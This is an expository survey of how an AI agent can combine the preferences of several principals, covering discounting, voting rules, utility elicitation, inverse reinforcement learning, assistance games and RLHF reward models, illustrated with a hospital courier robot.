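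Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, work out what this does to a shared plan. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can pay $1 million each to expand it, after which each earns $6 million a year. During the year of expansion they earn nothing. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The discounted totals, in millions of dollars, are:

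| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand the hotel at once and Bob never would. The sum of their utilities is highest if they wait exactly two years. The hotel is the same in the third year as in the first, but by then Alice's weight relative to Bob's has grown from 1:1 to 4:1.

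An agent that carries out this plan has to count the years. If it looks only at the hotel and starts each year with equal weights, it will always conclude that waiting two more years is best, so it will never expand and the sum will be 13.5. The engineers of a hospital robot could easily make this mistake by rerunning its planner every morning with the original weights. An agent that can't count the years can raise the expected sum to about 13.67 by expanding with probability 1/4 each year.

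Bahmani and colleagues prove that there is always a best plan that depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. After enough steps, this plan follows the preferences of the most patient principal and uses the others' preferences only to break ties. An algorithm can find such a plan efficiently unless two discount factors are extremely close. In one example with factors of 10/19 and 11/21, which differ by less than 0.003, the agent counts for 762 steps. Finding the best plan that ignores the step count is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

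The proof shows only what follows from adding discounted utilities with fixed starting weights, not that patient people deserve more influence. If the hospital imposed a common discount factor, neither side would lose influence over time, but the function would no longer represent the preferences of anyone with a different factor. Resetting the weights each year protects Bob but results in a plan that the owners would have rejected at the start.

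### Different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, studied in 2017 what happens when they don't. He asked which policies are Pareto optimal by the principals' own expectations, meaning that no other policy looks at least as good to all of them and better to one. He found that, after a history h of actions and observations, the agent has to choose the action that maximises

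Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(h) × Eᵢ[uᵢ | h, action].

Here Pᵢ(h) is the probability of the agent's observations, given its actions, under principal i's beliefs, and Eᵢ is the expectation under those beliefs. The agent therefore shifts weight towards the principals who predicted its observations best.

Suppose the intensive care nurse thinks there is an 80% chance that the north lift will fail tonight, while the surgical nurse thinks the chance is 20%. The robot could promise to choose A if the lift fails and B if it doesn't. Each nurse then thinks she has an 80% chance of getting her way, so the intensive care nurse expects a utility of 8 and the surgical nurse 4.8. A coin toss would give them only 5 and 3, so both prefer the promise, which is in effect a bet between them. If the lift fails, weights that started equal become 4 to 1 in favour of intensive care. If both nurses give the same odds every night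 and treat the nights as independent, three failures in a row make the ratio 64 to 1.

This follows from the Pareto condition, but the nurses agree on the bet only because they disagree about the lift, and they can't both be right. Greaves notes that Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont objected to this kind of Pareto condition, arguing that people are sovereign over their tastes but not over the facts. That objection is convincing in a hospital, where the maintenance log probably gives a better estimate than either nurse, and a nurse's patients shouldn't lose medicines because she misjudged a lift. If the robot uses one set of probabilities for everyone, Harsanyi's weights stay fixed. Critch's result matters more where the principals trust no common source. Two governments, for example, might refuse to build a shared machine without a bet of this kind.

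### Voting and ranks of authority

Most voting rules use only rankings, so doubling all of one voter's utilities doesn't change the result. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rules for recommendation systems in which separate AI agents represent users, businesses and third parties such as local communities. Each agent submits a ranked list, and a voting rule combines the lists. Under the *Borda* rule, an option gets more points the higher it appears on each list. *Copeland* counts how many other options it beats in head-to-head majority votes. *Ranked Pairs* accepts head-to-head results from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle. *Kemeny* looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the lists. Forster and colleagues haven't yet tested their framework on users.

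These rules can disagree. Suppose three nurses rank the robot's night routes north, east, south, and two rank them east, south, north. North beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins under Copeland. Borda, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second, gives east 7 points, north 6 and south 2, so east wins. Someone has to choose the rule, just as someone had to choose the weights. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that every rule for ranking three or more options has limits. If a rule produces a collective ranking from every possible set of individual rankings, places one option above another whenever everyone does, and compares any two options using only people's rankings of those two, then there is one person whose strict preferences always prevail.

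Voting also discards information that the robot needs. Two nurses mildly annoyed by a detour can outvote one whose patient is in danger. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes more generally that majority preference can conflict with individual liberty or the protection of minorities. A vote on outcomes also doesn't settle whether the robot should risk leaving with a low battery, so the nurses would have to vote on that gamble separately.

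Companies that build AI systems have mostly published an order of authority instead. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the *operators* who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order. The order isn't strict, because an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also care about people who aren't its principals. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system-level rules, developers, users and finally default guidelines. A lower level can't override a higher one, but the higher levels leave many decisions to developers and users.

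A strict order of authority needs no common scale. If the hospital outranks the nurses, the robot follows the nurses' preferences only where the hospital has none. In Arrow's terms, the hospital is a dictator. Such an order satisfies the Pareto condition but escapes Harsanyi's conclusion by violating the continuity axiom, since no benefit to a nurse, however large, can outweigh the hospital's slightest preference. This is why a published order of authority needs protections for people lower down. However, the two companies' documents mainly rank instructions, and people with no right to give instructions can still have interests that count. For example, a patient in the corridor can't redirect the robot, but it should still avoid hitting her.

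### "The values of humanity"

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that "the values of humanity" can't guide a machine, although developers sometimes say that an AI system should serve humanity as a whole. The more people we include, the fewer preferences they all share, and everyone alive shares practically none. The only values they might all share are abstractions such as justice or welfare, which are too vague to serve as objectives. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that values change over time and that AI systems may themselves change the values used to judge them. For example, people who grow used to machines that act independently may come to approve of behaviour that they would once have rejected.

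LaCroix's argument works against a target made up of whatever everyone shares, but a weighted sum isn't such a target. The two nurses have no favourite in common, yet any pair of positive weights gives a complete ranking of their options. People don't agree on the weights, or on whether to add utilities at all. *Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, rejects even an agreed sum, because preferences that are coherent and locally legitimate have often led societies into dysfunction and collapse. It recommends aligning AI with people's aspirations, but these also conflict and so raise the same questions about weights.

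Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling give the best reply to LaCroix. In a 2025 paper, they accept that people will keep disagreeing about values and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. People who disagree about an outcome can often agree on how to decide it, as they do with courts and elections. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. LaCroix doubts that real institutions can be fully legitimate when some participants have far more power and expertise than others. He adds that a fair procedure doesn't guarantee that engineers will translate its result into a good objective, or that anyone can check what the system does. These difficulties are serious, but they don't show that the target is meaningless. A hospital committee that represents both wards, publishes its weights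 and hears appeals is imperfect but still better than an engineer who picks the weights alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is a more ambitious reply from 2004. As *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes it, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, find the desires that converge, and use them to generate its utility function. Better-informed people might agree on much more than people do now, so LaCroix's observation that present preferences barely overlap doesn't refute CEV. If the nurses disagree only because one of them doesn't know that the surgical patients have a spare supply, extrapolation would resolve their disagreement.

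How well CEV works depends on how much disagreement is of this kind. If the nurses know all the facts and each still cares more about her own patients, the AI will need weights after all. Extrapolation may also have no unique result, since the same person might end up with different values depending on what she learned first. *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if people rely on an advanced AI to work out what they would want, they can trust its answer only if the AI is already aligned. A small-scale version of CEV avoids part of this problem. The hospital can give both nurses the stock records and the maintenance log, ask them again, and settle any remaining disagreement by bargaining or voting.

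## Finding out utilities by asking

Before a hospital can combine its nurses' utilities, it has to find out what they are. *Elicitation* does this by having people choose between options and calculating their utilities from those choices. Asking a nurse to rate a late delivery out of ten doesn't help much, because a seven has no fixed meaning.

### The standard gamble

The classic method is the *standard gamble*, which turns the construction in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof into an interview. Suppose an interviewer wants to know how much a head nurse minds a box of dressings arriving late.

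1. The interviewer gives the best outcome (dressings on time) the value 1 and the worst (no dressings at all) the value 0.
2. The nurse chooses between a certain late delivery and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst.
3. If she chooses the late delivery, the interviewer raises p. If she chooses the gamble, the interviewer lowers it.
4. When she no longer prefers either, the interviewer records p as the utility of a late delivery.

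This nurse chooses the late delivery when p is 0.5 or 0.9, but chooses the gamble when p is 0.99. At 0.95 she is indifferent between them, so a late delivery has a utility of 0.95. If each question halves the range in which this indifference point can lie, seven questions are enough to find it to within 0.01.

Interviewers often need less precision than that. In the insulin example, the robot should recharge whenever a late delivery has a utility above 0.8, so it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 0.85 or 0.95. A single question would show whether the utility is above 0.8, but answering it would mean making the same choice the robot faces. Elicitation is worthwhile when the same utilities will guide many different decisions.

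The method works badly when the worst outcome is far worse than the rest. Suppose the scale also includes a patient being knocked to the floor, which now gets the value 0, and the nurse judges a missing box of dressings equal to a 0.999 chance of the best outcome. A late delivery then has a utility of 0.999 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.99995. Few people could say whether they would switch at 0.9999 or 0.99995. It is therefore better to compare neighbouring outcomes first and link the scales afterwards, as in this calculation.

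People also misjudge probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the systematic ways human choices depart from expected utility, along with sensitivity to wording and to the first number mentioned. If the nurse reacts to a 5% risk of no dressings as though it were 10%, the interviewer will record her utility for a late delivery as 0.95 when it is really 0.90.

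Health services use such gambles to calculate quality-adjusted life years. If people judge a year with some condition to be as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of a healthy year and a 20% chance of death, a drug that gives ten such years provides eight quality-adjusted years. Officials can then compare treatments by their cost per adjusted year. The answers depend on whom they ask. Poole and Mackworth point out in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* that most sighted people rate blindness very low, because they imagine having to relearn how to live. A health service that adopts sighted people's rating values a year of a blind person's life less than a year of a sighted person's.

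### Many attributes

An *attribute* is one respect in which outcomes differ, such as punctuality or noise. A delivery round with six attributes, each with five levels, has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible outcomes. Two of them fix the ends of the scale, and each of the others needs its own standard gamble. Adding a seventh attribute with five levels multiplies the number of outcomes by five.

Interviewers reduce the number of questions by assuming that attributes contribute separately. Suppose deliveries are either on time or late, and either quiet or noisy. One coin toss decides between "on time and quiet" and "late and noisy". Another decides between "on time and noisy" and "late and quiet". Both tosses give an even chance of punctuality and an even chance of quiet, and they differ only in which levels go together. If the nurse is indifferent between the tosses, then

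u(on time, quiet) + u(late, noisy) = u(on time, noisy) + u(late, quiet).

With "late and noisy" at 0, the utility of the best delivery is the utility of punctuality alone plus the utility of quiet alone. Attributes that always pass this test are *additively independent*, and the whole function is then a weighted sum

u(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ),

where each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. For six attributes with five levels, the interviewer needs three gambles per attribute for the middle levels and five more for the weights. That makes 23 gambles instead of 15,623.

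The assumption can fail. If a ward needs both insulin and syringes, a nurse would much rather toss a coin between getting both and getting neither than between getting only insulin and getting only syringes, since each is useless without the other. Weaker forms of independence, which also help in turning goals into utilities, allow for such interactions but require about one more constant.

### Asking about results instead of decisions

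Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, elicited utilities for allocating donor hearts and then found a policy to maximise them. The current US rules for adult hearts combine six levels of urgency with blood type and distance to form 68 ranked tiers, and rank patients within a tier by waiting time. Officials are considering a points system for hearts like the one they adopted for lungs. To set the weights for such systems, they ask people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type and distance, matters more when all else is equal. Other researchers ask which of two patients should get the organ.

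Zilberstein and colleagues object that these questions confuse means with ends. Giving hearts to the sickest patients reduces deaths on the waiting list, but a very sick patient may live only a short time after the operation, so someone choosing between two patients has to guess what a rule would do across thousands of cases. Even good answers give only a rule for ranking patients, and an optimiser needs an objective. The researchers instead asked about the results of the whole system. In one question, option B gained 10.4 life years per heart, compared with 9.7 for option A. It also led to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for people from poor communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

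A hospital could likewise ask nurses to compare two months of deliveries instead of asking which ward the robot should visit tonight. But monthly totals omit things that some people care about, such as whether the robot passed over a patient for a bad reason. These are also part of the outcome, so designers would have to add them as further results or as limits on the policy.

### Why the study assumed a simple function

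A utility function is *monotone* if an improvement in one result never lowers it. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we know only that two people's utilities over d results are monotone, the information needed to find the option with the highest total utility at least two times in three grows exponentially with d in the worst case. An answer of "A", "B" or "too close to call" supplies less than 1.6 bits, so the number of questions also grows exponentially.

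The proof gives each person a private list of acceptable options, each of which does well on a different half of the results. No option beats another on every result, so you can't infer anything about options outside a person's list from the options on it. The best total comes from an option on both lists, and finding out whether the lists share one takes communication roughly proportional to the number of possible options. There are only 20 possible options for the six results in the heart study, but 184,756 for 20 results. The theorem is a good reason to assume some structure when there are many results, though it doesn't favour any particular one.

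The researchers chose the most common function, a *linear* one. They put each result on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied it by a fixed weight. This is stricter than additive independence, because raising waiting-list survival from 50% to 60% must be worth as much as raising it from 80% to 90%. Participants compared only guaranteed outcomes, not gambles, so the sizes of the differences in utility come from assuming linearity. The function therefore treats a sure 60% survival rate and a coin toss between 50% and 70% as equally good, although the researchers never asked participants about this.

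### The two-phase algorithm

The first phase uses *cutting planes*, in which each answer rules out the weights that contradict it. Suppose a nurse cares only about punctuality, with an unknown weight w, and quiet, with weight 1 − w. She chooses between two months of deliveries, one scoring 0.3 higher on punctuality and the other 0.3 higher on quiet. If she chooses the more punctual month, w must be more than 0.5. She is then asked whether she would accept 0.3 less quiet for 0.1 more punctuality, which is worthwhile only if w is more than 0.75.

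With six results, the possible weights fill a five-dimensional region. The algorithm finds a central point in this region and constructs two options that would be equally good under the weights at that point. The options differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. The algorithm then asks which option is better. It asks up to 30 of these questions, stopping early if the region becomes small enough. This phase is fast in practice, but it can stall before reaching the required accuracy.

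The second phase, *sieving*, starts with a grid of millions of hypothetical options, represented as arrows of equal length in six dimensions. A person with linear utilities most prefers the arrow that points the same way as her weights, so finding her favourite reveals the weights. In each round, the algorithm picks some options at random and asks her to rank them by choosing between pairs. It then discards every option that, given her answers, cannot be better than her current favourite. Each round removes at least half of the remaining options on average.

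For d results and a permitted error of ε, the expected number of questions is at most on the order of

d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)),

plus the questions from the first phase. Any method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε). These guarantees assume that people answer without mistakes. In simulations with random mistakes, the two-phase algorithm had 30% less error than a rival that asks close to the theoretical minimum number of questions.

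### What the participants wanted

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey. More than half had doctorates, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded another 22 people who gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. The survey can show that the method works, but such a small group of academics willing to answer some 40 hard questions can't represent transplant patients or the public.

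Each participant then answered ten more random questions as a test. The fitted functions predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% without those marked "too close to call". The 75.8% rises to 91.2% if predictions within 0.1 in utility count as correct. This margin is generous, since the optimised policy eventually beat the current one by only 0.13.

The researchers also tested whether language models could predict choices better than the linear function by reading people's reasons. Thirteen participants had written explanations for some of their choices. Three models received each person's earlier answers and explanations and predicted the test answers. Without the fitted weights, they were right 64.6% to 73.1% of the time. With the weights, the best model reached 79.2%, against 82.3% for the linear function, a difference of four out of 130 test answers. These results don't justify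 replacing the linear function, but the comparison is too small to show that people's utilities are linear.

The researchers scaled everyone's weights to a common length and averaged them to get a single utility function. Maximising that function maximises the sum of the participants' utilities on the common scale, which is one way to weight different people. Averaging also hides disagreement. The weight on transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few participants must have cared about these transplants far more than the rest.

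### What the optimised policy achieved

The researchers simulated heart allocation using real records from 2019. For January to March, a program worked out the best allocation in hindsight, and a neural network learned to imitate it without seeing the future. They used the April to December records to test the resulting policy, the current rules, and a greedy policy that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

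| Result | Average weight | Current policy | Greedy policy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
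| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Total utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |
| Competitive ratio | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The *competitive ratio* is a policy's utility divided by the utility achievable with perfect foresight, which was 0.466. The optimised policy had a ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.66 for the current policy, and was better on everything except distance.

Most of that improvement didn't require elicitation. The greedy policy, which ignores the other five results, already achieved 0.122 of the 0.133 gain in utility. The elicited weights mainly improved fairness, raising the transplant rate for poor communities from 60.8% to 66.2% while slightly reducing life years. The ratios also depend on the participants' own utility function. Experts designed the current rules without one, so 0.66 measures how good those rules are only to the extent that the 26 participants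 wanted the right things. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. Statistical models estimate it, and a policy that favours high estimates will probably score higher because of some of their errors.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to ask for

Elicitation assumes that people have preferences before anyone asks. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants compared candidates for a kidney in ten separate sessions and did not always answer repeated questions the same way. The heart study would have missed such changes because it asked its test questions straight after the others.

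More questions will help if people have fixed utilities and merely make mistakes in reporting them. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. What people say they prefer can depend on when someone asks, and they adapt their preferences to what is available to them. A preference also omits the reason behind it. Suppose a nurse wants the robot to avoid the day room because the patients there are frail. If those patients move to another floor, her reason will apply to that floor, but the robot will still give the same weight to avoiding the day room.

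Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some values can't readily be compared. A person might have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom, and find neither better. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the matter, but it might not. The heart survey's "too close to call" button doesn't distinguish indifference from difficulty comparing, and the algorithm treats both as near-equality. Participants pressed it for only 12 of the 260 test questions, but that may be only because people choose when they think they're expected to.

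Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Choices mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction, and a list of preferences doesn't separate them. An interviewer also can't ask about everything, and needs a theory of what matters to choose the questions. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to know to ask about promises under pressure. The heart study had this problem because its researchers and clinical advisers picked the six results. A participant who cared most about patients' quality of life after surgery couldn't show it by choosing A or B.

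Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick" models of value, which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. One existing method, *Moral Graph Elicitation*, uses a language model to interview people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks people to go beyond slogans and say what they think deserves attention, for instance whether she could talk to a trusted mentor. Participants then judge whether someone who shifts from one value to another in that case becomes wiser, and the method combines these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

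The best reply is that a machine has to make trade-offs whether or not anyone has stated them. Poole and Mackworth's example is spending money to protect schools from earthquakes. Many officials refuse to weigh money against children's lives, and they tend to undervalue the children when they don't make the trade-off explicitly. A moral graph may show that nurses care about rest and about prompt treatment, but it doesn't determine how many woken patients a punctual delivery is worth, and the robot's planner needs that number. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical". If people construct preferences while answering, interviewers can help them do it well by explaining the options, asking again on another day and letting them revise their weights after seeing the resulting policy.

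This reply works better for some machines than for others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept a single numerical score for narrow tasks without sharp moral dilemmas, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Most of the courier's work is like that. Allocating hearts is also narrow, but it is full of moral dilemmas, so the concession applies to it much less clearly. The concession doesn't apply to a general assistant that serves someone for years while her values change. For that case, they propose replacing her preferences as the target with a standard of good assistance, under which the assistant helps her understand a hard choice and leaves the decision to her.

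## Inferring utilities from behaviour and feedback

A hospital that can't spare its nurses for long interviews can let the courier robot watch them work, or ask them to pick the better of two deliveries. Either way, engineers must assume how people's choices relate to what they want, and the choices alone can't confirm that assumption.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The input is a description of the environment (its states, the available actions and where each action leads) together with a person's policy (what she does in each state) or a sample of her behaviour. The output is a reward function that makes her behaviour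 optimal.

A reward fits if, in every state, the person's action leads to at least as much total reward as any other action would. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write Ng and Russell's condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state, and γ is the discount factor. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the person's policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if she follows her policy, so the condition compares the values she can expect after her own action with those after action a.

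A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because someone who gains nothing from any outcome can't do better by acting differently. Engineers could require her behaviour to be the only optimal one. That excludes zero, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes on the paper, points out that it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

A nurse always walks from the pharmacy to her ward by the north corridor rather than the south. Rewards of 1 for north and 0 for south fit her behaviour, but so do 100 and 0, or 0 and 0. She may like the quiet or the daylight, or she may want to pass a coffee machine. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This method selects a reward, but not necessarily the nurse's own.

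Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because a reward's zero point and unit, like a utility's, make no difference to behaviour. Amin and Singh show that watching the same person in several environments can remove the rest, except that a constant reward fits any behaviour. For example, if a nurse takes the north corridor, which is both quieter and brighter, the observer can wait until builders are drilling there. If she still takes it, she isn't choosing it for the quiet. When the observer can choose how actions lead from state to state, a few such experiments are enough.

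Varying the discount factor can also help identify rewards. Suppose coffee one step later is worth 2 to the nurse and her discount factor is 0.5. The coffee adds 1 to the value of going north, as would a reward of 1 for the corridor itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coffee adds 1.8, while the corridor reward still adds 1. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that knowing the optimal policy under two discount rates can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, for agents whose choices include a known kind of randomness. A hospital can't adjust a nurse's patience, but it can compare her choices on quiet and busy nights.

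### Separating wants from planning

So far, the nurse has been good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For the nurse, these three pairs all give the same π:

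| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | 1 for north, 0 for south | She wants to go north |
| Always picks the worst action | −1 for north, 0 for south | She wants to avoid north |
| Goes north whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She doesn't care |

Further observation can't decide between the three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and all three pairs predict the same behaviour. But they imply different ways to help the nurse. A robot that clears a corridor for her should clear the north one under the first pair and the south one under the second.

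When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Such a program needs only a little extra code to apply the planner to the reward and produce π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. A program for π, in turn, needs only a few more lines to produce any row of the table. For example, the first reward is "1 if π would take this action, otherwise 0". The three pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair that fits can be.

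A realistic account of the nurse is probably longer, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need such details for every bias, so a preference for simplicity would favour the crude pairs over the realistic one.

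This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the realistic pair and make the planner reverse it back before planning, the new pair produces the same behaviour and is almost as simple. But it implies that the nurse wants the opposite of everything she really wants.

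People infer each other's wants every day and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Knowing how someone thinks would help, but using that knowledge also requires assumptions. In their example, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and judge from his confidence that she will lose. Her reasoning differs in the two cases, but an observer who inspects it has to know which part represents her estimate of her chance of winning.

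### Assumptions that restore an answer

Most methods assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. Serious mistakes are then rarer than minor ones. The assumption rules out the nurse who always picks the worst action.

The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. The nurse might take the north corridor on 30 trips because an outdated notice says the south lift is broken. If she valued the corridors equally and chose at random, the probability of this run would be about one in a billion, so the program wrongly infers that she prefers the north corridor, and each further trip strengthens that conclusion.

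Other assumptions narrow down the reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as quiet and distance, so that only the weights are unknown. Ramachandran and Amir start with a probability for each possible reward and update it as they observe the person's actions. Neither assumption specifies how well the person plans.

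Researchers have also built particular biases into the planner, such as impatience that is strongest for short delays. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews this work. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues found that a mistake about which options the person had can be catastrophic. A robot would make that mistake about the nurse if it didn't know the south corridor was locked. Learning the planner from data is possible in principle but has proved very difficult in practice.

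Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to eliminate ambiguity and false assumptions completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains. How much these problems matter depends on what the inferred reward is used for. If the courier robot only copies the nurse's route through the same building, a wrong reward does no harm as long as it produces the right route. In a new building, the reward has to reflect why she chose that route.

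### Assistance games

An engineer can also leave the robot uncertain about the utility function and let it learn as it works. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the human knows its parameters, written θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ, updates these probabilities after each human action, and picks its own action to maximise

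Σ P(θ | the human's actions so far) × E[u_θ | robot's action].

Suppose the robot courier assigns a 60% probability to the nurse wanting insulin first and 40% to her wanting dressings first. The right order is worth 10 to her and the wrong order 0, so bringing insulin first has an expected utility of 6. Asking her first would give a utility of 9, because the interruption takes away 1, so the robot should ask. Now suppose that before it asks, she glances at the medicine fridge, which she does 90% of the time when she wants insulin first and 30% of the time when she wants dressings first. The probability that she wants insulin first rises to about 82%, but asking is still better until that probability reaches 90%.

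The human also has a reason to teach. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues prove that a human who acts as she would alone can leave both players worse off than necessary. On the robot's first shift, the nurse might walk around the day room even when it is empty, to teach the robot. The detour takes her a minute and may spare patients months of disturbance. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that the robot's uncertainty can also give it a reason to leave its off switch working.

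Real tasks have far more than two possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a method for large assistance games and applies it in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards.

But assistance games still face the problem of separating wants from planning. The courier's update relied on the 90% and 30% figures, which came from a model of how the nurse behaves. If she glanced at the fridge because its alarm was beeping, the robot learned the wrong thing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the robot's update depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the action it sees.

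*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the robot assumes the human has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. If some of her values can't be compared, there is no true function to discover. This is a serious objection to machines that advise people on how to live, but it matters much less for the order of two deliveries, where the nurse can tell the robot what she wants.

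### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of chatbots ask people to compare responses. Raters see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers then train a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to give each response a score r that predicts these choices:

P(a over b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

If the two scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If a scores 1 point higher, it predicts that 73% of raters will choose a, and if a scores 3 points higher, 95%. The engineers fit the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

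The formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, applies the assumption of noisy rationality to two options. It estimates how much people prefer a response from how consistently they choose it. It also assumes that a single reward underlies all the choices. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) observes that most methods therefore treat disagreement between raters as noise.

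### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of real disagreement among raters. It uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the day of the week.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer response A by 1 unit of utility and the other 40 prefer B by 10, on a scale that everyone accepts. Each rater reliably chooses the response she prefers, so A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. But B has the higher total utility, since the preferences for B sum to 400 units and those for A sum to 60. If the 40 preferred B by only 0.1, they would make the same choices, but the preferences for B would sum to only 4 and A would have the higher total. No method can identify the response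 with the higher total utility in both cases from these comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

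The result in the worked case depends on raters never making mistakes. If each rater's errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the 60 would choose A only 73% of the time and the 40 would almost never choose it. A would then win about 44% of comparisons, and B would win the majority. The strength of people's preferences therefore affects the data only through their errors, and only if those errors have the assumed form.

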